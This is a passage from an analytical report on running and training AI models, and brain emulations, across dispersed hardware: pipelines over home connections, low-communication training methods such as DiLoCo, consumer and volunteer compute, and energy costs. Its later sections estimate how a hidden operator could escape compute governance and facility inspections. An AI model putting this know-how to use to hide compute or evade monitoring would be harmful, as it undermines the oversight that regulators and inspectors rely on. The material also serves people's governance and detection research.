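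BloomBee uses the waiting time more deliberately by dividing the texts into groups, so that a card computes one group while another group's activations are travelling. Chen and colleagues tested it on three cards, with a 30-billion-parameter model generating 32 texts at a time. On a local network with 45,000 Mbit/s links, it generated up to 117 tokens a second in total. When they limited the links to 20 Mbit/s, it generated 67. Output fell by less than half even though bandwidth fell more than 2,000-fold, but at the lower speed each text grew by only about two tokens a second.

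*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026), a design for AI computing in space, points out a drawback of longer pipelines. They need more texts in progress to stay full, and each text needs cache memory on every machine. At Epoch AI's figure of about 7 GB per 8,000 tokens, the forty minds in the example would need 280 GB of cache, or 35 GB on each of the eight machines. That is more memory than an RTX 5090 has, even before it loads any parameters.

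An operator could give the minds shorter memories or move part of the cache to the computer's ordinary memory. In one test, Chen and colleagues moved 30% of the cache, which let them raise the number of texts from 32 to 128, but total output rose by only 14%. A pipeline can therefore make up for much of its delay by running more minds, until memory runs out.

### What the working systems have achieved

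The first well-known system of this kind was Petals, which lets volunteers host parts of a large model. *Petals* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) reported that the system ran BLOOM on consumer graphics cards at about one token a second. The table gives results from Petals and three later projects.

| System | Model | Hardware | Network | Measured speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petals, Borzunov and colleagues, 2023 | BLOOM, 176 billion parameters | 14 private and university servers | Internet, Europe and North America | 0.83 tokens/s for one user |
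| Parallax, Tong and colleagues, September 2025 | Qwen3, 32 billion | Five RTX 5090s and two RTX 4090s | Separate data centres, 10 ms apart | 0.40 requests/s in total, against 0.11 for HexGen |
| BloomBee, Chen and colleagues, April 2026 | LLaMA, 30 billion | Three graphics chips | Internet, California, New Jersey and Canada | 108 tokens/s for 32 texts, about 3.4 each |
| Office PCs, Berenbaum and Venkatachalam, August 2026 | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Two laptops | Wi-Fi | 16.3 tokens/s for one user, 44.0 for two with guessing |
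| Office PCs, Berenbaum and Venkatachalam, August 2026 | Llama 3.1, 70 billion | Four PCs | Internet, through a relay server | 5.42 tokens/s for one user with guessing |

The Parallax figure counts whole requests, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. It is better evidence of how much good scheduling helps than of how fast one mind would run.

The small model in the laptop test fitted on one laptop, where it generated 24.5 tokens a second. Splitting it reduced the speed for a single user by a third, though the network accounted for only about 6 of the 61 ms per token. When Berenbaum and Venkatachalam added a delay of 100 ms per hop, the plain pipeline dropped to 2.8 tokens a second. With guessing and two users, it reached 11.2 in total. They consider 5 tokens a second the minimum for interactive use, and each user got slightly more than that.

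These results are fairly strong evidence that an operator can spread a model of around 100 billion parameters over several sites and run it at roughly the speed of speech. There is less evidence for bigger models. BLOOM is the largest model in the table, and Kimi K3 has about 16 times as many parameters. The formula should still hold for a model that size, but its pipeline would have more stages and more machines that could fail.

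Home computers crash, and their owners switch them off. When a machine leaves the pipeline, its part of the cache is lost, and a simple system would have to start the text again. Petals keeps a copy of everything it has sent to each stage, so a replacement machine can rebuild the missing part. Borzunov and colleagues tested this with a smaller version of BLOOM that wrote 1,024 tokens while one message in a thousand failed. The failures slowed a system that restarted each time from 15.5 tokens a second to 0.48, while Petals slowed from 10.7 to 7.8. A failure would therefore pause a digital mind instead of erasing everything since its last backup. An operator who owns all the machines would also see fewer failures than one who relies on volunteers.

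### Splitting a brain emulation

A brain emulation can't be split into a pipeline, because brain regions constantly send signals back and forth. In *Digital Twin Brain*, Lu and colleagues advanced their simulated brain in steps of 1 ms, and the machines exchanged spikes after every step. With steps of that length, the sites of an emulation running in real time could be at most 200 km apart. In practice they would have to be much closer, because the computing has to fit into the same millisecond.

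Luckily for the operator, nerves are slow too. A spike takes time to travel from one region of a real brain to another, and a message between computers can take that long without changing the result. If the fastest nerve path between two regions takes 5 ms, the computers that simulate them can be up to 1,000 km apart. Neighbouring neurons have much shorter delays, so the operator would keep them on the same site and cut the brain along its long connections. Running the emulation slower than real time relaxes the limit further:

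maximum distance = 200 km × shortest nerve delay between sites (in ms) × slowdown

The slowdown is 1 at real-time speed and 10 at a tenth of that speed. If the simulation leaves out nerve delays, the length of a time step replaces them.

The simulation by Lu and colleagues ran 65 times slower than real time at best. Each 1 ms step took 65 ms, which the machines spent computing and exchanging data within the cluster. A signal can travel 13,000 km through fibre in that time. If the machines were split between sites 10,000 km apart, signals would add 50 ms to every step and raise the slowdown to about 115 times, unless the software could overlap this delay with the other work.

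Bandwidth can also be a problem, depending on where the operator divides the brain. The corpus callosum, which joins the two halves of the human brain, has around 200 million nerve fibres. If each fibre carries seven spikes a second and each spike takes four bytes to describe, two sites running half a brain each would exchange about 45,000 Mbit/s in real time. If the brain ran 65 times slower, they would exchange about 700 Mbit/s. A company could rent either connection, but each site would still need about 10,000 chips, so splitting a brain in two does little to hide it.

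Spreading the same emulation over 20,000 homes with one chip each looks hopeless. Each chip would hold about 4.3 million neurons and produce 30 million spikes a second, or roughly 1,000 Mbit/s of data. In the model of Lu and colleagues, the average 3 mm cube of cortex connects to 170 others, so each home would have to send many of its spikes to perhaps a hundred others. With a 20 Mbit/s upload, the emulation would run about 5,000 times slower than real time and simulate less than two hours of brain activity a year. This estimate is crude, but even a tenfold improvement would bring that to less than a day.

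*CerebroSim* (2026), a simulator for about 100 trillion synapses on one supercomputer, saves memory by computing synapses when it needs them instead of storing them all. That could reduce the number of chips an emulation needs. The method presumably works only for wiring that follows a rule, so a copy of a particular person's brain would have to store its actual wiring. *CerebroSim* also reports that spikes between distant regions waste network capacity and delay the machines. Both problems would get worse if the regions were simulated in different buildings.

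### What slowness costs the operator

Running minds slowly hurts an operator more on some tasks than on others. The steps in a long chain of reasoning have to happen in order, so adding more minds doesn't speed it up much. A mind can think through a million tokens in under three hours at 100 tokens a second, but needs more than four and a half days at 2.5 tokens a second. That delay would be a serious handicap for an operator who wants to beat a competitor to a discovery or react to events as they happen.

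Other work splits up easily. Chen and colleagues designed BloomBee for jobs that can wait, such as going through large collections of documents or writing reports. Forty slow minds, each working on a separate document, would finish about as soon as one mind running forty times as fast, though their first results would arrive later.

One server with data-centre chips can run a trillion-parameter mind at full speed, so an operator who wants useful work from large language models and can get such servers has little reason to spread one mind over 20 homes. Splitting a mind mainly appeals to people who can only get consumer hardware, either because they are volunteers pooling what they have or because the authorities track the better chips.

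An operator might care only about how much subjective experience there is, perhaps because they believe that more happy minds make the world better. If a computation is what makes a mind, a token should involve as much experience after a long wait as after a short one. Forty minds at 2.5 tokens a second would then have as much experience in total as one mind at 100, so this operator would lose almost nothing to time in transit as long as other minds keep the pipeline full.

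An operator with no deadlines might not need a pipeline. Borzunov and colleagues note that a machine that loads a model piece by piece from slower storage can still produce a lot of text in total if it works on many short texts at once. The operator could therefore put a batch of extremely slow minds on each home computer, with no traffic between the homes. A mind that wrote one token every 100 seconds would produce about 650 words a day. The batch would have to be large to make up for this slow speed, but the minds' caches would soon fill the memory, so the total output might still be low.

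Adding another language-model mind to fill the idle time takes only some cache, but adding a second brain emulation would take thousands more chips, even if the processors were idle most of the time. Each emulated person has their own synapses, and the first person's already fill the memory. A human emulation running at a sixty-fifth of normal speed would also occupy a large cluster all year and live through less than a week. This would be a poor use of chips for almost any purpose, so a dispersed population of human emulations is much less likely than one of language models.

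## Training minds over slow links

A pipeline can run a large language model over home connections because the machines pass each other only small activations. Training is much harder to spread out because the machines have to agree repeatedly on changes to every parameter, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them. Since 2023, engineers have found ways to cut the traffic this requires by a factor of hundreds or thousands, and groups of volunteers and small companies have trained models with up to 72 billion parameters over the internet. The operator of a digital population may not need to train this way, since anyone who has a trained model can copy it.

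### The obstacle

In each training step, a language model reads a batch of text and predicts every next token. The software then calculates how strongly and in which direction to change each parameter to improve the predictions. This list of changes is the gradient. When several machines train one model, each usually keeps a full copy and reads its own part of the batch. The machines average their gradients and all apply the result, so their copies stay identical. Engineers call this data parallelism.

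Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out how long this would take over home connections. Its example is a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters and took about 235,000 training steps. The gradient has one 32-bit number for each parameter, and every machine has to send one gradient and receive another. At 60 Mbit/s, a typical upload speed for a home, one step takes:

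2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days

The whole run would take about 5,000 years. If each exchange were limited to ten minutes, the machines could train a model with at most about 600 million parameters.

### How DiLoCo works

DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, lets each site train alone for a while before it exchanges anything. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, describe it as a repeated round:

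1. Every site starts with the same model and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for a fixed number of inner steps, often several hundred.
3. It subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The difference is its pseudo-gradient, which contains everything the copy has learned in the round.
4. The sites average their pseudo-gradients.
5. They apply this average to the model they all started from. This is the outer step.
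6. Every site takes the updated model and begins the next round.

In its simplest form, the outer step is:

new shared parameters = old shared parameters − learning rate × average pseudo-gradient

Douillard and colleagues added momentum, which carries over part of the change from earlier rounds, because plain averaging performed poorly.

The sites now exchange data once per round instead of once per step, so rounds of 500 inner steps cut the traffic 500-fold. The result differs from ordinary training because the copies drift apart during the round, and the average of several good models can be worse than any of them. The method still worked well in the main experiment, in which eight sites trained a model with 150 million parameters and exchanged updates every 500 steps. The finished model had a perplexity of 15.02 (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts new text, so lower is better),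 compared with 15.30 for ordinary training with the same data and number of steps. A run with eight times as many ordinary steps reached 14.72 but took eight times as long.

With 500 inner steps, Epoch AI's figure of 5,000 years would shrink to about ten, which is still far too long. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, simulated training the same 671-billion-parameter model with 300 inner steps. The sites needed links of 1.7 Gbit/s to spend even half their time computing. That is far less than the 324 Gbit/s needed for ordinary training, but still 28 times the speed of the home connection.

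### Sending less and waiting less

The easiest way to send less is to round the numbers, which engineers call quantisation. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) sent 4 bits per parameter instead of 32, which is enough for a sign and a rough size. They found no loss of quality, even in models with billions of parameters. The sites still add the numbers at full precision, because rounding errors could otherwise build up.

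A site can also send only its largest changes, which is sparsification. On its own this would throw away most of what the copy had learned. Error feedback prevents that: the site stores whatever it didn't send and adds most of it to the next round's changes. A small change that keeps pointing the same way will eventually be large enough to send. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, sent 64 of every 4,096 values, with 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. Compared with sending everything at 32 bits, the saving is:

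(4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) ≈ 146 times

In exchange, some of a site's changes to the model reach the other sites several rounds late. The site also has to store the unsent changes, which take up about as much memory as the model itself.

These methods reduce total traffic, but a site still has to send its whole update at once and wait for the averaged result. Streaming DiLoCo divides the model's layers into fragments and exchanges them one at a time, which lowers peak traffic. Sites keep training while a fragment is in transit, so the averaged fragment arrives a few steps late and each site blends it with its own newer version. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues estimate that sending fragments, training during transfers and rounding to 4 bits together cut the required bandwidth about 100-fold. In their simulations, sites with links of 1 to 5 Gbit/s spent 95% of the time computing, and a model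 with 100 billion parameters needed hardly more bandwidth than one with a billion. A bigger model has more to send, but each step also takes longer to compute, which leaves more time to send it.

Overlap can make training unstable. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tried it without the fragments on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and training broke down after 500 to 900 steps. Overlap also saved almost no time on slow links, because the recommended delay is at most five steps and a slow exchange takes much longer. The paper proposes that the sites use an approximate average instead of an exact one, which they can partly compute while they train.

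A slow or broken site can still hold up all the others. Google DeepMind's Decoupled DiLoCo removes most of this waiting. Each site trains at its own pace and sends fragments to a central synchroniser, which merges whatever has arrived and gives more weight to sites that have processed more data. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, so one failed roughly every 26 seconds. Chips split into eight independent groups spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% in ordinary training, even with software that drops failed chips and carries on.

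However, merging too early harms the model. In a test with chips of different speeds, when the synchroniser merged as soon as one group had reported, the average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Waiting briefly for the slower groups raised the score to 37.0 without leaving any chips idle. The largest model in these experiments had 9 billion parameters, so the method may not work as well on frontier models. An operator who used it in secret would also have to hide the synchroniser.

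Most of these methods assume that each site can hold a full copy of the model, and training a model takes far more memory than running it. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues count 12 bytes per parameter for training, because the optimiser (the software that applies the gradient) stores two extra numbers for each. A model with 32 billion parameters needs 384 GB for training, but only 16 GB to run at 4 bits. DiLoCo adds another 8 bytes per parameter, though a site can keep most of those in ordinary memory. The alternative is to train on a pipeline of smaller machines. Epoch AI reports that the start-up Pluralis Research trained a model with 8 billion parameters this way, after finding a method to compress the activations up to 100-fold.

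### Training runs over the internet

Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 was an early large-scale test of DiLoCo. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong et al., 2024) describes training a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens in 42 days, which took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Thirty contributors lent servers on three continents. Up to 14 servers ran at a time, each with eight H100s, and they trained for 38 minutes between exchanges. A typical exchange took under two minutes when all the servers were in the United States and nearly eight when they were spread around the world, so the servers spent about 96% of their time computing in the first case and 83% in the second.

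The run also showed how fragile such a network can be. When a new server joined, the others paused for 30 to 60 minutes while it copied the model. When four of the twelve servers dropped out at once, the team had to go back to an earlier saved version.

Covenant-72B is about seven times as large. Lidin and colleagues trained it on 1.1 trillion tokens and described it in March 2026 as the largest run of its kind. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the run used about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Anyone with suitable hardware could join without approval, and the software tested their updates and rejected those that didn't help. At least 70 participants contributed, about 17 at a time, each with eight or more of Nvidia's B200 chips. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) reports that the method had already worked on a model with 8 billion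 parameters.

Lidin and colleagues report 70 seconds of communication for every 20 minutes of training, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. This probably required faster connections than the 110 Mbit/s up and 500 Mbit/s down that they mention. By the compression arithmetic above, each participant had to upload about 2 GB per round and, with 20 participants, download about 37 GB. The download alone would take about ten minutes at 500 Mbit/s, and the chips would be computing only around two-thirds of the time.

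On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, against 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in the usual way on nearly twice as many tokens. It did worse on some other tests. Covenant-72B is therefore roughly as good as a model of its size from 2023, which is impressive for a network of strangers but far behind the best current models. Size alone doesn't guarantee a good score. Psyche Consilience, a decentralised model with 40 billion parameters and slightly more training data than Covenant-72B, scored 24.2% on MMLU, about what random guessing would give.

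*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) trained an existing model with 32 billion parameters using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. Contributors' machines wrote solutions to maths and programming problems, and a central cluster used these solutions to adjust the model and sent out a new version. Each version was 62 GB and took about 14 minutes to reach everyone, but almost no time was lost because contributors kept working with the old version while they waited. The contributors did about 4.5 times as much computing as the central cluster. The finished model was only slightly better at maths than the original, so the run is better evidence about logistics than about how to make a strong model.

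A large company with several medium-sized data centres can do this much more easily than a network of homes. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States, using links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. Training was more than 20 times faster than it would have been with conventional synchronisation. Models trained with this method averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, against 64.4% for ordinary training. Data centres can often get this speed from existing links.

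### The penalty for many copies

Averaging works less well as the number of copies grows. Charles and colleagues trained models of various sizes with up to eight copies and compared their loss, a measure of prediction error, with that of ordinary training on the same amount of data. With eight copies, the loss was 3.9% higher for a model with 35 million parameters but 1.1% higher for one with 2.4 billion. With two copies, models with at least 2.4 billion parameters had slightly lower loss than they did with ordinary training.

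A loss 1.1% higher sounds trivial, but developers have to spend a lot more computing to lower the loss even slightly. On the trend that Charles and colleagues fitted for ordinary training, making up 1.1% takes about a quarter more computing, and making up 3.9% takes more than twice as much. Epoch AI's overall estimate is between these, at 1.5 times the computing for eight copies. It then extrapolates to 10,000 copies and gets a penalty of about 6. This matches a simple rule in which every eightfold increase in copies multiplies the penalty by 1.5:

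penalty = 1.5^(log₈ 10,000) = 1.5^4.43 ≈ 6

Epoch AI calls this extrapolation naive, and nobody has tested anything close to 10,000 copies. The 2023 DiLoCo experiments went up to 64. Going from 8 copies to 64 took eight times as much computing and lowered the perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96, though a model that small may have had little left to learn. However, results from Charles and colleagues suggest that the penalty is smaller for larger models, so it might be well below 6 for a frontier model.

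A sixfold computing penalty would not stop a determined government, but the project would need six times the chips or take six times as long, and either would increase the chance that somebody notices. The penalty also gives the operator a reason to use fewer and larger sites, which are easier to find.

### How far behind the frontier

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth as much computing as frontier models such as Grok 4. The computing used in these runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, the gap would close in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that training networks will gather enough hardware to close it this decade, though it estimates that a network on the scale of Bitcoin's could have trained a 2025 frontier model.

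Comparing INTELLECT-1 with Covenant-72B suggests slower growth. Covenant-72B came out about 16 months later and used about eight times as much computing, an increase of nearly fivefold a year. At that rate the gap would not be closing, though two runs are weak evidence for a trend.

The thousandfold gap applies to open networks of volunteers and small companies, and is weak evidence of what a state or a rich company could do with its own hardware. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the 10^25 FLOP at which the EU's extra duties begin. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, modelled training above existing and proposed compute thresholds on dispersed hardware and found it feasible at extra cost. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) had reached a similar view from a quick look at the literature. It argues that a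 state willing to break an agreement could easily afford a training run that cost 30% more, so inspectors would have to watch smaller clusters too.

It therefore seems likely that a well-funded operator could already train a fairly advanced model, though probably not the world's best, without one enormous building. This is a serious gap in facility monitoring as a way to detect hidden AI projects.

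### Why a population may not need training

Copying a finished model is far easier than training one. At 4 bits per parameter, a 671-billion-parameter model takes about 12 hours to send over the same 60 Mbit/s connection on which training would take 5,000 years. Each site needs to receive the model only once and can then work alone, because inference needs no communication between sites, as Jaghouar and colleagues note. The operator may not have to train anything, since very large open-weight models already exist.

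A brain emulation needs a scan instead of a training run. Sending a petabyte of brain data at 60 Mbit/s would take more than four years, but the operator could put it on disks and drive it there. The 20,000 chips needed to run the emulation would be a much bigger problem.

Training would still matter if no published model is a mind and making one takes a new design and a very large training run. A limit on training could then prevent the population from ever existing, but only until somebody trained such a model and its parameters leaked or were published. Even before then, small adjustments to existing models would be hard to prevent, because they take so little computing. When Lidin and colleagues adapted Covenant-72B for conversation, they used 14.8 billion tokens, about 1.3% of the number in the main run.

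Minds might also keep learning throughout their lives. Some learning doesn't change the parameters, as when a language model keeps notes and reads them later. If the parameters do change, each mind can learn from its own experience alone. The minds would gradually diverge, as people do, and their sites would have nothing to exchange. The sites need to synchronise only if the operator wants the minds to stay alike or share new skills.

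Minds that learn separately would need more hardware. Even if they started as identical copies, they could no longer share one set of parameters on the same machine. Each would also need memory for training, which at 12 bytes per parameter is 24 times what a 4-bit model takes to run. A mind with 32 billion parameters would no longer fit on a home graphics card, at least while it was learning. The operator could reduce the hardware needed by training only a small set of added parameters, but minds that each change deeply would be harder to disperse than minds whose parameters stay fixed.

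An operator who wanted the minds to stay alike could do all the training at one site, as in INTELLECT-2. The traffic would be modest, since a mind that writes 100 tokens a second produces about 35 MB of text a day, and a new 4-bit version of a 32-billion-parameter model takes 36 minutes to download at 60 Mbit/s. But if the site needed the same share of the computing as in INTELLECT-2, it would contain nearly a fifth of the population's total, which for a large population could be a data centre big enough to find. The operator could shrink the site by training on only a sample of what the minds wrote.

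Synchronising with DiLoCo would avoid the large central site. But after every round, each mind would receive the group's average in place of its own changes, so anything that only one of them had learned might fade. An operator who cared about the minds as individuals would have a good reason not to use DiLoCo.

The limits of dispersed training protect more against hidden frontier models than against hidden populations. Secretly building the world's most capable model takes an enormous amount of training, which slow links and the penalty for training with many copies make harder. Creating a hidden population of a million minds may only require downloading one and copying it.

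## How much computing lies outside large facilities, and what it costs to use

A digital mind is easy to copy, but every copy needs hardware to run on. An operator who avoids large data centres has to use smaller ones or the machines in homes and workplaces. There is plenty of this hardware, though much of it has too little memory to be useful, and running a mind on it usually takes more electricity than in a large facility.

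### The stock of AI chips

In December 2025, Epoch AI put the world's stock of AI computing at 15.7 million H100-equivalents. The largest site, Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, had about 300,000, or less than 2%. Epoch AI has since raised both figures. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were running. Epoch AI now lists New Carlisle at 470,000 for the same date, or 2–4% of the total. It expected SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee to reach 1.1 million in July 2026, and its *AI chips* page described that site as the world's largest in November.

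The largest site has doubled in size every seven months since 2024, only slightly faster than the total stock of computing has grown. That stock tripled in 2025, so the largest site probably still holds a few per cent of the total.

Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that more than 60 very large AI data centres were running or under construction in July 2026, with a total of about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the world's deployed AI computing. The 12 million probably includes unfinished buildings, because the sites on Epoch AI's list add up to only about 9 million at the start of July. If the world's stock kept tripling every year, it was around 35 million by then, so a share of roughly a quarter looks about right.

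Around three-quarters of AI computing therefore lies outside the 60 or so largest known sites. Most of it is in ordinary data centres, many of which belong to the same few companies, so it isn't dispersed in the way a hidden operator would want.

### Computers that people already own

Epoch AI counts only dedicated AI chips. According to its methodology, the figures for Nvidia exclude gaming cards, so the 20 million does not include consumer hardware.

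The table gives rough estimates of how much computing lies outside large facilities. Each total is a round number of devices multiplied by the peak 16-bit speed of a typical one, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. The last column assumes 4-bit parameters and a fairly short text.

| Device | Number | Total on paper, H100-equivalents | Memory in each | Language model that fits |
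|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCs with an Nvidia RTX card | 100 million | 5 million | 8–12 GB on the card | 8 billion parameters |
| PlayStation 5 consoles | 80 million | 1.6 million | 16 GB, shared | 14 billion |
| Laptops without a gaming card | 500 million | 1 million | 8–16 GB, shared | 8 billion |
| Smartphones | 5 billion | 5 million | 4–12 GB, shared | 1–4 billion |

Consumer devices have a total computing power of about 13 million H100-equivalents, roughly two-thirds that of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. If AI chip sales keep growing as they have, consumer devices will soon be a small part of the world's computing power.

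Memory is a bigger problem than arithmetic. A model with 32 billion parameters needs 26 or 27 GB, which is more than almost any of these devices has. If 2% of the gaming PCs had a card with at least 24 GB, two million of them could hold a model of up to about 27 billion parameters. A mind the size of Shiller's small example, with 7 billion parameters, would fit on most of the 100 million. The number of machines that could hold a mind therefore depends heavily on how small a mind can be.

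Pooling the gaming cards' memory doesn't make brain emulation practical, because home internet connections are too slow for even one emulation to run across the cards at a useful speed. The cards have about 800 PB between them, enough in principle to hold several hundred human brain emulations at 1–3 PB each.

Many of the devices are poor hosts for other reasons. Sony doesn't let owners run arbitrary software on a PlayStation, and a phone that computed all day would overheat or run down its battery. The realistic consumer pool is mainly gaming PCs and the better laptops.

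### What volunteers and miners have assembled

Nobody could get access to all of this hardware, so a more useful measure is how much of it anyone has managed to combine. Epoch AI uses two comparisons for networks that train models over the internet, and both also apply to networks that host minds.

Folding@home peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s, more than the world's top 500 supercomputers combined at the time. Only about 2,400 H100s would match that at peak performance. On Carlsmith's estimate, this is enough computing for about 2,400 brain-like minds. It would support 1.7 million of Shiller's small minds, though the network's graphics chips might not have had enough memory for them.

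This comparison may overstate what a hidden operator could do. Folding@home's volunteers knew what their computers were doing and approved of it, and the peak came in spring 2020, when people wanted to help with COVID-19 research. To recruit that way, a hidden operator would have to either lie to the volunteers or tell them the secret. Folding@home's work was also easier to hand out, since each computer received a separate task and could send back the answer later. On the other hand, graphics cards are much faster now, and Folding@home didn't pay anyone.

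The Bitcoin network is far larger. Its computers, called miners, compete to solve puzzles, and the winners receive new coins. Epoch AI estimates the value of the equipment from the network's speed, about 943 exahashes (943 × 10^18 guesses) a second, and one mining company's cost of $30 million per exahash:

943 × $30 million ≈ $28 billion

Epoch AI rounds this to $30 billion and says the same money would buy about a gigawatt of AI data centre. OpenAI had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to 1.7 million H100-equivalents, so one gigawatt is equivalent to about 900,000 H100s. A network that size would have several hundred times the computing power of Folding@home at its peak.

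Bitcoin may mislead in the opposite direction from a charity, because its miners work for money. The network pays them about 450 new bitcoins a day, worth billions of dollars a year, and an operator who wanted to attract as much hardware would presumably have to offer a similar amount. The mining machines are useless for running digital minds, since they can do almost nothing except guess at Bitcoin's puzzles. Many of them also sit in large industrial sites, so the network is less dispersed than its reputation suggests.

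AI hardware costs much more than Bitcoin hardware for each watt it draws. The same company reports that its mining machines use 15 joules per trillion guesses, so a network of them as fast as Bitcoin's would draw about 14 GW. Thirty billion dollars of AI hardware draws about 1 GW. A hidden population whose hardware cost as much as Bitcoin's would therefore use far less power than Bitcoin does, and money would probably limit its size before electricity did.

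Epoch AI concludes from the two cases that the largest networks for training over the internet could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000. Even the low end of this wide range would be enough to run a considerable population of small minds.

### The loss of batching

Data centres run language models cheaply by batching, in which a chip reads the parameters once and uses them to generate a token for each of many minds. An operator who runs one mind on each home graphics card loses this saving and has to store a full copy of the parameters for every mind.

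For a group of minds on one chip, the limits are:

tokens per second = minds × memory bandwidth ÷ (parameters + minds × cache)

energy per token = power ÷ tokens per second

Batching saves a great deal when the caches are small, but less when long memories make every mind's cache large, because the chip has to read all the caches as well as the model's weights.

The 32-billion-parameter model needs about 17 GB for its parameters on Epoch AI's assumptions, and 2 GB for overheads. An H100 has 80 GB, so it has room for eight minds with caches of 7 GB (8,000 tokens) or 61 minds with caches of 1 GB. An RTX 5090 has room for one mind with the larger cache or 13 with the smaller one.

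According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a data centre draws roughly twice its chips' rated power, or 1,400 watts for each H100. A home PC with an RTX 5090 draws about 700 watts at full load. The results below are calculated from specifications, and real hardware would be slower.

| Hardware | Cache per mind | Minds | Tokens per second, all minds | Joules per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 in a data centre | 7 GB | 8 | 367 | 3.8 |
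| RTX 5090 at home | 7 GB | 1 | 75 | 9.4 |
| H100 in a data centre | 1 GB | 61 | 2,620 | 0.5 |
| RTX 5090 at home | 1 GB | 1 | 100 | 7.0 |
| RTX 5090 at home | 1 GB | 13 | 777 | 0.9 |

Minds with long memories use about 2.5 times as much energy per token on home cards as in a large building. Minds with short memories use 13 times as much if each card runs only one mind, but only 1.7 times as much if the operator fills the card. For short memories, an operator can therefore avoid most of the extra energy use by filling the cards, without moving the minds into a large building.

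A million minds with long memories would draw 700 MW on home graphics cards and 175 MW on 125,000 H100s in data centres, though they would run somewhat faster on the home cards. Using four times the power would ruin a company selling access to a model, but an operator who badly wanted to stay hidden might accept it.

Larger models run much worse on home computers. An operator would have to spread each copy of a trillion-parameter model over many homes or use small sites with proper servers, where a single server could run a reasonable batch. The cheapest way to disperse models of this size is probably to use as few sites as the operator is willing to risk.

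### Older chips, idle hours and breakdowns

Operators who can't buy new AI chips may have to use old ones. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the B200, released in 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 from 2020. A population running on A100s would therefore need about three times as much electricity as one on B200s for the same arithmetic.

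The supply of old chips is also limited. The world's stock tripled in 2025, so chips from before that year made up only about a third of it by the end of the year, and their owners had kept most of them. Epoch AI found that leading chips from the V100 onwards trained frontier models for a median of 3.9 years after release, and they can do less demanding work for longer.

For an operator, using other people's idle hardware now looks less promising than it did in December 2025, when Epoch AI thought that a significant share of AI chips might sit idle for long periods. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, and Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting a graphics chip rose by about 30% in 2026. Owners therefore have a strong reason to fill the gaps that must still exist between jobs.

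Home computers spend much more of their time idle, if only because people sleep. Suppose a volunteer's PC is available for eight hours a day. The operator could pause each mind for the other 16 hours, or keep three PCs for every mind and move it between them. Sending a 7 GB cache over a 60 Mbit/s connection would take about 16 minutes. Sending the text itself, which is about 32 KB, would be much quicker, because a fast graphics card in the next machine can recompute the cache in a few seconds.

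Breakdowns do little harm for the same reason. When separate minds run on separate machines, a crash stops only the minds on that machine, and another machine can resume them from a recent copy of the text. This is much easier than keeping a pipeline or a training run going. The operator mainly needs spare machines, and having to supply three times as many PCs is a much heavier burden than occasionally losing a sentence.

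Dispersal would hinder a brain emulation far more. Its state is the whole brain, so moving it means transferring a petabyte or more, and a failure in any part could delay the rest.

### Several large sites under one owner

Companies that want more power than one place can supply also have reason to spread their computing over several sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10 GW training run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. A 4,800 km ring of dedicated fibre-optic cable would connect the sites. Combining gradients across them would take up to a quarter of a second per training step, adding at most five days to a 100-day run.

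The network connecting the sites would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres, so distance adds little to the cost of a project this big. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single campuses up to about a gigawatt, because separate sites mean more permits, more points of failure and harder engineering.

Splitting the computing among 23 sites would not hide it, because each site would still be a large building that inspectors could visit. The smallest would have about 110,000 chips and draw 300 MW, nearly as much as the 350 MW that xAI's Colossus used when Epoch AI wrote. The cables would also make the network easier to detect, since laying them would require thousands of kilometres of trenches.

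Europe may end up with something similar for different reasons. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026), in *Pooling Europe's compute*, a report for the research institute RAND, count about 123,000 H100-equivalents in operation in Europe at the start of 2026, against 1.4 million in the United States. The American figure is about a tenth of what Epoch AI's counts imply, so the two presumably don't measure the same thing. Europe's clusters are each too small for frontier training. Linking them would let several countries train a model together, and power would be easier to get because utilities are more willing to supply several smaller sites than one giant one.

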